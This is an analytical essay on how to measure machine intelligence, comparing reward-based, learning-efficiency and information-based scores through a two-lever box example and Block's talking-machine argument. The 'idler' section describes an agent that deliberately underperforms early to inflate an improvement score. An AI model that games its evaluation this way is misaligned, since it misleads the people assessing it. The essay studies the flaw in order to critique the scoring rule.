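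The choice of resource, actions or program length, can reverse the ranking of two programs. For example, both might try to open a keypad lock with a random 100-digit code. One stores the code and enters it. It needs only 100 key presses, but for almost any code it must be at least about 330 bits long, because a random code has no shorter description. The other tries every possible code in order. It can be much shorter, since it only has to count upwards, but it may need around 10^102 presses.

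An outside choice therefore remains, but it is now a choice of resource instead of goal. This may still be an improvement, because circumstances sometimes settle the resource, as when a robot runs on a battery, and engineers can often agree on what is scarce when they disagree about what is worth doing. But a measure of intelligence in general assumes no particular circumstances that could settle the resource. Legg and Hutter would also resist putting execution time or energy into the reward, since they keep computing limits out of their definition.

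Using program length also makes the measure depend on the choice of universal machine again. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) argues that complexity is a matter of interpretation, a measure of "form, not function". Counting actions avoids the need to choose a programming language, but the count still depends on what qualifies as one action. A robot arm needs 100 presses to enter the code, while a device with an "enter stored code" button needs one.

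### Competence and its rate of improvement

McCane describes intelligence in two dimensions. Competence is how well an agent performs relative to the "oracle optimum", and learning efficiency is how quickly competence improves with experience. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that supplies answers without using any resources.

The two-lever box can illustrate the idea, although it uses ordinary reward instead of intervention complexity. If the oracle reveals which lever pays, the optimum is a reward of 1 per pull. A fourth agent, the clumsy expert, has been told which lever pays but pulls the wrong one by mistake 20% of the time. The table gives each agent's average reward as a percentage of the optimum.

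| Agent | Pull 1 | Pulls 2–4 | Pulls 5–10 | All ten pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 50% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Slow learner | 50% | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Clumsy expert | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fixed agent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is the total reward divided by ten, so summing the reward is equivalent to averaging competence over the whole test. The slow learner and the clumsy expert have the same average, although the slow learner starts out ignorant and becomes perfect while the clumsy expert starts well and never improves. Reporting competence and learning efficiency separately would distinguish them.

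Neither number is enough alone. The clumsy expert and the fixed agent both fail to improve, so they would get the same score for improvement even though their results differ. The quick learner, the slow learner and the fixed agent would all get the same score for competence at the first pull. Competence also changes with experience, so an examiner who reports it has to state when in the test it applies, which brings back the problem of where learning ends and testing begins.

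### What an examiner could calculate

McCane's separation theorem shows that the difficulty of computing intervention complexity depends on the choice of resource. If the resource is the number of actions, a computer can calculate it in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the resource is program length, no algorithm can calculate it without an oracle.

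Familiar problems show why such a difference is plausible. A computer can find the shortest route through a maze by searching outwards from the entrance and visiting each square once. A maze with 10,000 squares takes about 10,000 visits, although the number of possible routes may be far larger. Finding the shortest program that does a job is harder, because a shorter candidate may still be running and no general method can determine whether it will ever finish.

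McCane quantifies the "information-theoretic content of learning" as the difference between the versions with and without an oracle. To see what this could mean, suppose the keypad locks permanently after one wrong code. A program without an oracle must then contain the code, which takes about 330 bits, while a program that can ask an oracle for the code may be very short. The difference is close to the amount of information the agent would have to learn. If the keypad allows unlimited attempts, a short search program can find the code without an oracle, so most of the difference disappears. Program length alone does not reflect the enormous number of attempts, which Sunehag would call grind.

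Measuring learning this way is awkward because the version with an oracle and the difference can't both be computable. If they were, adding them would give the version without an oracle, which is impossible to compute. The action count is easier to use, but it doesn't provide the same measure of information.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) explains that limiting the number of steps in a test does not by itself make an agent's expected reward computable. The agent might, for example, never finish choosing its next action. The expected reward can be computed if there are finitely many actions and observations, the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions, and the agent has a computing limit at each step. The two-lever box meets these conditions once the examiner sets the computing limit. Each pull has two possible actions and two possible rewards, so there are at most 4^10,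 or about a million, complete histories to check.

### Why leave learning out of the reward?

A minimal reward depends only on what an agent achieves, not on how it learned to do so. In chess, a checkmate counts the same whether the player learned it from a book, a teacher or a million practice games. If the reward also included points for good learning, a high total could reflect either more wins or better learning.

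Extra rewards can also change what the best agent does. Suppose an examiner wants to favour agents that explore and learn, and so adds 0.6 points whenever an agent changes levers in the two-lever box. The quick learner changes levers only if its first pull fails, so its average rises from 9.5 to 9.8. The slow learner changes more often and gets 10.1. An agent that alternates for all ten pulls, and never uses what it finds out, gets 10.4, so the best learner of the three now scores lowest.

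It is also unclear whether learning needs its own reward. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a lecture based on a paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Rich Sutton, describes a traditional approach that gives each ability a separate goal, such as object recognition for perception. The alternative is to give an agent one goal and let it develop whatever abilities help. In the two-lever box, an examiner who added marks for remembering the first pull would reward the same success twice.

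This is a good case against careless bonuses, but it does not rule out every reward for learning. If the examiner gives the 0.6 points only for the first change of lever, the quick learner scores highest again. Some designers also make learning progress itself the goal. One example is the reward for better compression of stored data in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026).

### One best policy, two rankings

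A reward can identify the best behaviour without determining how to rank the rest. Two scores for the two-lever box illustrate this. One is the average total reward, and the other is the average of 2 to the power of the total reward, so 8 wins count as 256 and 10 wins as 1,024.

| Agent | Average reward | Average of 2^reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 9.5 | 768 |
| Slow learner | 8 | 256 |
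| Fixed agent | 5 | 512.5 |

The quick learner is the best possible policy under both scores, because no agent that has to discover the winning lever can beat its ten wins in one box and nine in the other. But the scores rank the other two agents differently, because the second score gives ten wins so much weight that they outweigh the fixed agent's complete failure in the other box.

The quick learner ranks first under any score that increases with the number of wins, so infinitely many scores have the same best policy. These scores differ in how much they favour gambles. With 1.3 in place of 2, the slow learner still beats the fixed agent, but with 1.4 the fixed agent beats the slow learner.

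The second score can also fit the general form of the Legg–Hutter measure. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) uses the term "weighted intelligence measure" for any weighted sum of an agent's values across environments, with no negative weights. The average reward over the two boxes has this form. The average of 2^reward doesn't if every win is worth the same amount. But if the first win is worth 1 point, the second 2, the third 4 and so on, then R wins are worth 2^R − 1 points in total. Averaging these totals ranks agents as the second score does, but with every score lower by 1.

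A defender of minimality could answer that a minimal reward excludes extras like the growing payments, but whether they are extras depends on the goal. Suppose each win feeds a colony of bacteria that starts with one cell, and each feeding doubles the colony. The final number of cells is then 2^reward. The doubling matters to someone who wants as many cells as possible, so a plain count of feedings leaves out part of their goal, but it is irrelevant to someone who wants as many feedings as possible.

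Minimality can therefore remove what a goal doesn't need only after someone has specified how much the intermediate results are worth. Specifying the best policy is not enough. Measuring competence has the same problem, because comparing performance with an optimum requires a scale. An oracle that knows which lever gives the reward gets 10 under the first score and 1,024 under the second. The slow learner reaches 80% of the optimum on one scale and 25% on the other, while the fixed agent reaches about 50% on both.

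McCane's proposal does supply a scale, because each resource gives its own reward. That answers part of the objection, but it makes the choice of resource more important, since the resource now affects how imperfect agents rank as well as which agent is best. An examiner also has to choose how to average over environments, and the ordinary mean is only one option.

Looking for the simplest reward doesn't solve the problem either. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) models human behaviour as a reward paired with a planner, which turns the reward into actions. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, we can describe a strong chess player as someone who wants to win and chooses well, or as someone who wants to lose and always chooses the worst move for that goal. The two descriptions have comparable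 complexity, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them. The paper also argues that a reasonable account of what people want is probably more complex than some absurd accounts that fit their behaviour equally well.

That result counts against the idea that the shortest description of a reward will be the right one. It doesn't refute intervention complexity, because it is about inferring a reward from behaviour, whereas McCane derives one from the environment.

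### Actual and potential ability

In *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) had already separated what an agent can do from what it could learn to do. They observe that people usually judge animals, including humans, on what they could become. For example, people credit a newborn with the capacity for language even though it cannot speak. Potential ability usually refers to how likely an individual is to attain an ability, and how quickly.

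Computers make this idea puzzling because a universal Turing machine can run any program. Giving it a chess program is, in a sense, teaching it chess. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, asks whether such a machine could acquire any ability if someone "educated" it properly and speed didn't matter. If so, an empty laptop would have the potential for every ability that a program can have, memory permitting. So would every other universal machine, and potential could no longer distinguish between them. Hernández-Orallo adds that humans are in a way universal machines too.

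Much of the puzzle disappears when we consider how quickly and how probably an agent would acquire an ability. If a universal machine receives random bits, the chance that they begin with one particular 1,000-bit program is 2^(−1000). A child who grows up among people talking will very probably learn to speak, while an empty laptop in the same room will learn nothing. If they are instead surrounded by engineers installing software, the laptop may acquire new abilities faster than the child. Potential ability therefore depends on which environments the agent is likely to meet, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out. An examiner has to choose those environments, just as the Legg–Hutter measure needs weights.

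Charles Spearman, the psychologist who proposed a general factor of intelligence, suggested a similar emphasis on rate. Hernández-Orallo quotes him as saying that this factor behaves like energy, but that there is good reason to think of it as power, which is energy divided by time.

Potential can also disappear. Hernandez-Orallo and Dowe (2012), in *Potential Properties of Turing Machines*, distinguish permanent from transitory potentials. A computer may be able to run any program until it receives an instruction to ignore all further input. After that, no teacher can give it a new ability. What a machine could learn therefore depends on its current state as well as its design.

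Sunehag measures the distance between an agent's present state and a new skill by the length of the shortest additional input that would let the agent reach a required level of performance within a given amount of work. Suppose a chess program has been given the rules but nothing about endgames. With plenty of time, it can work out how to win with a king and rook against a king, so it needs no extra input. With a tenth of a second per move, it may need a page of advice. Another program that worked out the endgame earlier and kept the results could do without the page. The difference in input reflects what the second program had already learned, and it appears only when work is limited.

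However, the shortest input assumes an ideal teacher who knows exactly what the agent is missing. An empty laptop needs no more than the shortest suitable chess program, even if it could never learn chess by watching games. The measure reflects how much information an agent lacks for a skill, which can differ from how quickly it would learn that skill through ordinary experience.

Potential ability is also difficult to measure in practice. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2024), in *Do artificial intelligence systems understand?*, point out that a measure can only quantify the behaviour an agent shows, not its potential. An examiner can give the agent a few lessons and watch it improve, but has to assume that the lessons are representative. Measuring actual ability requires a similar assumption about the tasks, but measuring potential ability requires both assumptions, so estimates of it are likely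 to be less reliable.

### The finished expert

Suppose a piano tuner learned the whole job years ago and now does it perfectly without learning anything new. A measure of current learning would give the tuner a score of zero, which seems absurd as a score for intelligence.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, avoids this verdict by using three quantities:

- Adaptive reach is the average probability that a system achieves its goal across a stated range of environments.
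- Useful structure is the information, in bits, that the system's internal state carries about things that matter for its goal, beyond what its raw observations already contain.
- Acquisition efficiency is the gain in useful structure divided by the energy that the system dissipates while learning.

Acquisition efficiency is ΔC/W, where ΔC is the gain in useful structure and W is the dissipated energy. When a trained system stops learning, ΔC is zero. Djordjevic concludes that the system has "zero current acquisition efficiency, not zero intelligence", because it keeps its useful structure and its reach.

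A small calculation illustrates the difference. In each of eight training episodes, an agent sees two random bits, one that determines the correct action and one that is noise. The rule learner stores only the relevant bit, the noise memoriser stores only the noise bit, and the table memoriser stores both. Djordjevic counts energy in units of the Landauer limit, the least energy physically needed to erase one bit. He estimates reach over 1,000 environments with between one and four bits of noise.

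| Agent | Useful structure | Energy | Acquisition efficiency | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 bit | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Table memoriser | 1 bit | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Noise memoriser | 0 bits | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The rule learner and the table memoriser both make every choice correctly in training. The table memoriser does worse afterwards, as expected if its table lacks unfamiliar combinations of noise. Once training ends, all three agents have a current acquisition efficiency of zero, so that measure no longer distinguishes an agent that always succeeds from one that always fails, although reach still does.

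The energy figures assume two bit erasures per episode for the rule learner and three for the table memoriser, and were not measured on a machine. The example therefore shows that the quantities can differ, but not by how much they differ in practice. The rule learner is 50% more efficient per unit of energy, but the two agents are equally efficient per episode, because each gained one useful bit in eight episodes. McCane defines learning efficiency in terms of experience, which is closer to the per-episode measure.

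The finished expert is a convincing objection to scoring only current learning. It is less damaging to a measure such as Chollet's, which assesses the learner that produced a skill and can use its record from training. The piano tuner's score of zero also doesn't show whether the tuner can't learn or has nothing left to learn at work. One tuner might master harpsichord tuning in a week and another might never manage it, yet both score zero while they tune pianos. An examiner would have to test them on harpsichords to tell them apart.

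Djordjevic and McCane disagree about where the goal comes from. Djordjevic treats the standard of success as a parameter that physics does not determine. It may be survival for an organism, or a goal set by someone else for a machine. He considers this dependence unavoidable and prefers to make it explicit, while McCane maintains that a canonical reward needs no outside values. The example of the bacteria in the two-lever box supports Djordjevic on this point, because the same sequence of wins can serve two different goals, and the agents rank differently under each. A resource function may determine how resource use is counted without determining which of those goals matters.

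### What two numbers leave unranked

With two numbers, one agent clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The quick learner ranks above the slow learner because both end up perfect and the quick learner gets there sooner. Neither the settler nor the explorer from the earlier example clearly ranks above the other, because the settler is better on speed and the explorer is better on final competence.

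Such cases could be common. Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree on about half of all pairs of agents and leave the rest unranked. Djordjevic's three quantities, if unrelated, would agree on only about a quarter. Real measures are probably related, since good learners often become competent, so the proportion of unranked pairs may be much smaller. Djordjevic accepts that some pairs stay unranked and describes the result as an intelligence profile instead of a complete ranking.

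If learning is measured separately, there may also be no single most intelligent agent. Leike proves that a policy has the highest Legg–Hutter score exactly when no other policy would gain more than it loses by comparison, with gains and losses weighted and added up across all environments. The weights let a large gain in one environment make up for a small loss in another. Without similar weights for competence and learning efficiency, there may be several agents that no other agent beats on both.

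Reporting only an agent's final level and the time it took to get there can also hide differences that a total would show. Suppose an agent finds the paying lever on its first pull, deliberately chooses the wrong one for the next three pulls and then behaves perfectly. Like the slow learner, it reaches full competence after four pulls, but it averages only 6.5 over the whole test, compared with the slow learner's 8. The full learning curve also shows this difference.

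Anyone choosing between agents must still combine the numbers, and the right way to combine them depends on the job. The clumsy expert succeeds on 80% of pulls from the start. The slow learner loses two pulls on average and then succeeds every time. Over nine pulls, the expert averages 7.2 successes and the slow learner 7. They tie at ten pulls, and at eleven the slow learner leads 9 to 8.8. An employer who knows both agents' learning curves can make this calculation for any number of pulls, but one who has only their published totals for ten pulls would have no reason to prefer either.

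## Can a goal refer to the agent's own learning?

A goal can refer to learning as easily as to winning. A language school wants its students to improve, and an examiner could score agents in the two-lever box by how much better they do at the end than at the start. McCane keeps such measures of improvement out of the reward. Whether they belong there depends on what information the score uses and whether it applies the same standard to every agent.

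### What a score can depend on

We can order goal-functionals by the information they use. Each row of this table allows everything in the rows above it.

| The score depends on | Example in the two-lever box |
|---|---|
| Single rewards | One point for each win |
| The whole history | A bonus for each change of lever |
| The policy | Whether the agent would change levers after a loss, even if it never loses |
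| Changes inside the agent | How much more certain the agent becomes about which lever pays |

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 methods of specifying a goal. They say one method can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determined whether the first method can express the second. They suspect that the most expressive methods are generally too hard to use for training agents.

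A bonus for changing levers depends on the last two pulls, so a score for whole histories can include it but a reward that depends only on the latest pull cannot. But even a score for whole histories, averaged over what might happen, can't express some goals. Suppose an examiner wants at least a 50% chance of nine or more wins and doesn't care about anything beyond that. If histories with nine or more wins score higher than the rest, raising their probability from 50% to 60% raises the average score, although the examiner doesn't consider that an improvement.

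A score based on the policy can distinguish agents whose histories are identical. When the left lever gives the reward, the quick learner and the fixed agent both pull left ten times and have the same history, so any score based on the history in that box is the same for both. A score based on the policy can rank the quick learner higher because it would have switched after a loss. Subramani and colleagues prove more generally that a function of policies can separate two agents that differ only in situations neither ever reaches. The Legg–Hutter formula separates the quick learner from the fixed agent in another way, by also testing both in the box where the right lever gives the reward.

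None of the 17 methods can distinguish between two agents that have the same policy but different internal workings, so the comparison doesn't cover the last row of the table. It also covers only agents that choose based on their current situation alone. Subramani and colleagues point out that all their negative results also hold for agents that use their whole history, as learning agents do, but some of their positive results don't.

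Any goal-functional is also limited because it gives each agent only one number. An examiner might want to rank agents by competence and use learning efficiency only to break ties. If both quantities can vary continuously, no way of assigning one number to each agent reproduces that ranking.

### When a goal can become a reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which this is true. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles that lead to different histories.

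Four of their conditions are standard axioms of rational choice:

- The agent can compare any two options.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- Adding the same chance of some third outcome to both options never reverses a preference.
- For any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

Preferences that satisfy all four correspond to a utility, which assigns a number to each history so that the better gamble is the one with the higher average utility. The reward for each step is the change in utility. If a history is worth 3 after four pulls and 5 after the fifth, the fifth pull gets a reward of 2. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so an examiner can turn any score for histories, including a score for improvement, into ordinary reward.

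The difficulty is that such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to calculate it. They need a fifth axiom to guarantee a reward that depends only on the latest step. Under this axiom, an early event may reduce how much all later outcomes matter by the same proportion, but it can't change which of them is better. The goal of doing something different in each of two rooms breaks the axiom, because the better action in the second room depends on what the agent did in the first.

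Bowling and colleagues also see a problem with defining a goal purely by the behaviour it calls for, as a ranking of policies. An agent that wants to win as often as possible in the two-lever box has to work out that one pull is enough to find the paying lever, whereas an agent whose goal is "pull left, and switch if you lose" only has to follow an instruction. They ask, "Surely intelligence involves more meaningful computation than this?" The objection is a good one, because an agent has less to work out when its goal specifies more of its behaviour. This makes the third row of the table less attractive than its expressive power suggests.

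A ranking of policies can also include preferences about things that never happen. In one of their examples, the only acceptable policy specifies a certain action for a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule this out by assuming that two policies that produce the same histories with the same probabilities serve every goal equally well.

### Rewards for learning progress and information

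Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that gets an internal reward for learning. The agent stores its whole history and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever it finds one, its reward is the number of bits saved, which Schmidhuber calls the steepness of the learning curve. Discovering the law of gravity, for example, would bring a large reward, because this short formula saves many bits in a record of falling objects.

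The 1990 version of this reward was for prediction errors, so an agent could watch a screen of random noise forever, because it would never learn to predict the next image. To avoid this, the 1991 version rewards improvement in prediction. Noise then brings no lasting reward, and neither does a dark room, where there is nothing left to learn. A 1995 version measures how much each observation changes the agent's probabilities.

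Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* goes further and makes knowledge the agent's only goal. This "new model of intelligence" needs no teacher to hand out rewards and aims to explore its world completely and optimally. Leike notes that, unlike AIXI, such an agent doesn't have to balance exploring against collecting reward.

The two main kinds are the entropy-seeking agent, which tries to get observations that it finds hard to predict, and the information-seeking agent, which tries to get observations that reduce its uncertainty about the environment. Suppose the box has a third lever that flashes red or green at random, and the agent knows this. Each flash is worth one bit to an entropy-seeking agent, so it can collect ten bits in ten pulls and learn nothing. An information-seeking agent gets nothing from the flashes and one bit from its first pull of either original lever.

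According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal, by the standard of their own goals, in all computable environments that don't involve chance. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) that in environments that do involve chance, the information-seeking agent ignores noise, avoids inescapable traps and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

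Information gain is the agent's uncertainty before the observations minus its uncertainty afterwards. Once we fix the prior (the initial probabilities), the history determines the later probabilities and therefore the gain, so the score is an ordinary function of history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to utilities for whole histories, and their framework covers Orseau's agents. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite history, so the framework also requires the designer to decide whether to treat that as the agent's death and, if so, what utility to assign to a history that ends early.

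*AIXIjs* (2017) describes knowledge as an objective quantity once the possible environments and a prior are chosen. An examiner's comparison of agents depends heavily on whose prior is used.

If the examiner supplies the prior, every agent faces the same standard. In the two-lever box, the examiner starts with equal odds, and the first pull of either lever reveals which one gives the reward. The quick learner, the slow learner and the fixed agent therefore all get the full score of one bit, even though the fixed agent never acts on what it saw. The score measures how much an ideal observer could have learned from the history, which may be more than the agent did learn.

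If each agent's own prior counts, the score is closer to what the agent learned, but the standard differs from agent to agent. Suppose a prejudiced agent starts out 99% sure that the left lever pays. If it learns that the right lever pays, its beliefs shift by about 6.6 bits on the 1995 measure, because it had given that outcome a probability of only 1%. If it learns that the left lever pays, they shift by about 0.01 bits. Its average over both boxes is 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for an open-minded agent and 0 for one that already knew the answer, so the worst-informed agent scores highest.

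Schmidhuber's saved bits raise the same problem. He stresses that what counts as interesting depends on the observer. For instance, people who know the conventions of twelve-tone music tend to appreciate Schoenberg more than people who don't. An examiner could make the saved bits a function of the history by fixing one compression program and its computing time for everybody, but then the examiner's program would be saving the bits, rather than the agent.

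### Environments that respond to what an agent would do

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, change the environment rather than the agent's beliefs. An ordinary environment responds to what an agent does, while an "extended" one can also run a copy of the agent and respond to what it would do in other circumstances. Alexander and colleagues propose measuring self-reflection by adding up an agent's rewards across all suitable extended environments, with the same kind of weights as Legg and Hutter.

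In one of their examples, a room contains a button a quarter of the time. When it does, pushing the button earns 1 and not pushing it loses 1. When there is no button, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment checks what the agent would do if there were a button, and takes away 1 if it would push or gives it 1 if it wouldn't. An agent that pushes every button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn. One that never pushes averages +0.5, even though it loses 1 each time it sees a button. Four standard learning programs, run for 100,000 steps, averaged between −0.24 and −0.50. They had no way to examine their own hypothetical behaviour, so they couldn't work out what caused the losses in empty rooms.

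This kind of score cannot be reduced to a function of what the agent does and sees in ordinary interaction. Alexander and colleagues prove this with two agents. One always takes action A. The other also always takes A, but would take action B if its previous action had been B, which never happens. They behave identically in every ordinary environment, but an extended environment can simulate each agent in that impossible situation and give a reward of 1 to the first and 0 to the second. Fixing a prior makes no difference, because the reward depends on the agent's policy and not on anyone's beliefs.

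Rewinding an ordinary environment and trying again would not have the same effect, because the agent would remember the first attempt and might act differently as a result.

All agents are held to one standard in the sense that they face the same list of environments and the same reward rules, but some rules require different behaviour from different agents. One environment rewards an agent for acting as it would if its learning rate, the setting that controls how strongly new experience changes its behaviour, were half as high. An agent with a rate of 0.2 has to act as if it were 0.1, and one with a rate of 0.8 as if it were 0.4. An agent that always does the same thing earns the full reward at every step, because halving its rate wouldn't change its behaviour. This is only one environment in an infinite sum, but it shows that a rule can refer to learning and still favour an agent that doesn't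 learn.

Alexander and colleagues also found that a simple "reality check" can raise some scores. The agent compares the actions in the history it receives with those it would have taken, and if they differ, it repeats one fixed action from then on. Its real history always matches, so its behaviour in ordinary environments stays the same. In simulations of situations it could never reach, it becomes completely predictable, which makes some extended environments easier to learn. In experiments, the change seemed to help some standard agents. We could call this a small amount of self-reflection, as its inventors do, or a trick that makes the test easier.

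### Goals that depend on the agent's expectations

The psychologist Samuel Gershman puts the agent's internal state into the goal itself. An ordinary objective, such as reward for checkmate, applies in the same way to any agent. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, wants to explain how people choose goals for themselves, and proposes an objective that depends on features of the agent. The main example is expected prediction error:

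**U = V − V̂**

V is the reward an agent can expect to earn by pursuing a goal, and V̂ is the agent's own estimate of it. The agent therefore prefers goals that turn out better than it expects. In a maze with a reward at the end, an agent that maximised value would stay at the end or walk the same route repeatedly. Once Gershman's agent predicts the reward correctly, U falls to zero and it looks for something new. Goals that are much too hard don't attract it either, because it makes no progress towards them.

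Formally, Gershman can turn this into an ordinary problem by treating the agent's internal state as part of the environment, just as one can treat hunger as external to the decision-maker. Given an agent's initial estimates and update rule, its history determines V̂ at every step. The objective is therefore a function of history, but a different one for each agent. Gershman accepts this and writes that a subjective function cannot serve as a universal objective.

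As long as the estimate V̂ stays fixed while an agent decides, the policy with the highest U also has the highest V. But subtracting V̂ can reverse the ranking of different agents. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the quick learner correctly expects to earn 9.5 in the two-lever box, while a pessimistic version of the fixed agent expects 1 and earns 5. The quick learner earns more, but its U is 0 and the pessimistic agent's is 4.

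Gershman anticipates some ways an agent could cheat and argues that they would fail. An agent that found everything rewarding would come to expect it, so its prediction error would disappear, and one that slowed its learning to keep its errors large would lose value. These arguments work for an agent choosing between its own options, but they don't help an examiner who compares agents with different expectations.

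Gershman also considers a mixture of ordinary value and prediction error, which reduces the problem. If ordinary value has weight α and prediction error has weight 1 − α, the quick learner scores 9.5α and the gloomy agent scores 4 + α, so the quick learner scores higher when α is above about 0.47.

### The idler

Problems can also have causes other than private beliefs. Suppose an examiner scores agents in the two-lever box by their reward in the last five pulls minus their reward in the first five. A new agent, the idler, learns on its first pull which lever gives a reward. It deliberately uses the other lever through pull five, then uses the rewarding lever from pull six on.

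| Agent | Pulls 1–5 | Pulls 6–10 | Improvement | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Slow learner | 3 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Fixed agent | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Idler | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The idler learns as fast as the quick learner and earns 4 less, but scores nine times as high. No agent that has to discover the paying lever can earn more on average than the quick learner, because the first pull earns 0.5 on average whatever the agent does, and the last five earn at most 5 in total. The slow learner also scores higher than the quick learner, even though it doesn't delay deliberately.

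This score is objective. It depends only on the history and is calculated the same way for every agent. An examiner could even give it as ordinary reward, with −1 for each win in the first five pulls and +1 for each win in the last five. Written that way, the score is obviously flawed, because it penalises early success.

If the goal is instead total reward plus half the improvement, early wins count at half value and late wins at one and a half times their value. The quick learner then gets 9.75, the slow learner 9 and the idler 7.75. The order is sensible again, but the slow learner is only 0.75 behind the quick one, compared with 1.5 under total reward alone. A bonus meant to favour learning therefore reduces the penalty for learning slowly. If improvement counts as much as total reward, early wins cancel out and all three agents get 10, as they would under a score for final behaviour.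 With any larger bonus, the idler scores highest.

This particular trick doesn't work with information gain. The total over the test equals the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end, so delaying doesn't increase it. The idler gains one bit on its first pull, as every other agent does.

People sometimes have preferences that resemble the idler's. Gershman cites studies in which people preferred a rising series of payments to other patterns, even when it paid less in total. Prediction error could explain this, because rising pay keeps exceeding expectations. This may be a good account of what satisfies people, but an employer who ranked staff by how much their output grew would make the same mistake as the examiner.

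### Explaining agents and ranking them

These functionals are best defended as descriptions of what drives an agent, since most were never meant to rank agents. A drive can be useful without being a fair standard. Gershman describes an experiment in which a box of stickers stood at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. When told to fetch the stickers, all the children walked straight to the box, but when told to play, most followed the spiral. If we scored the children on speed, we would rate the second group as less capable, although they may have chosen a goal that taught them more.

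Schmidhuber accepts that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that come from outside. AIXI needs no bonus for exploring, but he argues that agents with limited computing power should have curiosity built in when outside rewards are rare, because they could take far too long to discover its usefulness themselves. In experiments he reports, agents given curiosity rewards collected outside reward faster. His argument assumes that a better understanding of the world never does harm, and he explicitly sets aside cases where curiosity is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about agents that never stop exploring suggests that such cases can matter a great deal.

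The two-lever box shows why the drive and the score should stay separate. An agent that seeks only information has no preference between the levers after its first pull. If it then chooses at random, it earns 5, the same as the fixed agent. An agent that seeks both information and wins behaves like the quick learner and earns 9.5. An examiner who counts only wins can tell which drive works better here without putting either into the score.

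Sometimes knowledge is itself the goal, as when a government pays for a geological survey. An examiner can then ask every agent the same questions at the end and mark the answers against the facts. In the two-lever box, one question about which lever gives the reward would be enough. A prejudiced agent gets no extra credit for having been wrong at first, and an idler gains nothing by waiting. This score reflects learning only through what the agent can show it knows at the end. An examiner who also cares how much the agent had to learn has to measure that separately.

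A more radical option is to give up a fixed reward and measure how well an agent achieves convergent instrumental goals, which are subgoals that help with almost any final goal. Making few staples doesn't show that a paperclip maker lacks intelligence, but paperclip makers and staple makers both need energy, so an examiner could compare how well they obtain it. Information is also useful for most goals, so the measure would count learning without a special bonus. An agent that wants to lose in the two-lever box, like the one that keeps the lamp off, could then get credit for what it finds out.

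This would put agents with different goals on one scale, but it favours some goals over others. An agent that wants to shut itself down as soon as possible has little use for energy, so it would score badly however well it planned. A very impatient agent would also score badly, because gathering resources takes time. The measure is of little use for a task that takes a single step, such as answering a mathematics question. The examiner would also have to decide which subgoals to include and how to weight them, much as Legg and Hutter have to weight their environments.

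## Can two agents that behave alike differ in intelligence?

A score for improvement can distinguish two agents only if their behaviour differs somewhere. A harder case is a pair of agents that would now make the same choice in every possible situation, although one took ten minutes to reach that point and the other ten years.

Learning during the test cannot distinguish two agents that behave alike, because a policy lists what an agent will do after every possible record of play. Someone could print the quick learner's policy for the two-lever box as a table with one row per record. Each pull has two possible actions and two possible rewards, so ten pulls need 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^9 = 349,525 rows, of which the quick learner would only ever use 19. A machine that followed this table would switch levers after a loss, just as the quick learner does. One could write such a table for any other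 learning agent, though it might be infinitely long.

Two agents with the same table adapt in the same way to the same experience. If they still differ in intelligence, the difference must come from their training before the test, their inner workings or the resources they use.

### Block's talking machine

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all because their inner workings differ. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being smarter than someone else.

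His target is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improves the test, because judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block replaces the judge's verdict with a capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. He chooses "capacity" because someone who is paralysed, or pretending to be stupid, can be intelligent without giving sensible replies. His argument then has five steps:

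1. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. A large team with enough time could in principle list all those in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies in character, the team might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine could store the list. After each message, it would find the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, pick one at random and type the next sentence.
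4. This machine could reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it has the required capacity.
5. It nevertheless has "the intelligence of a toaster", because it only plays back what the team thought of.

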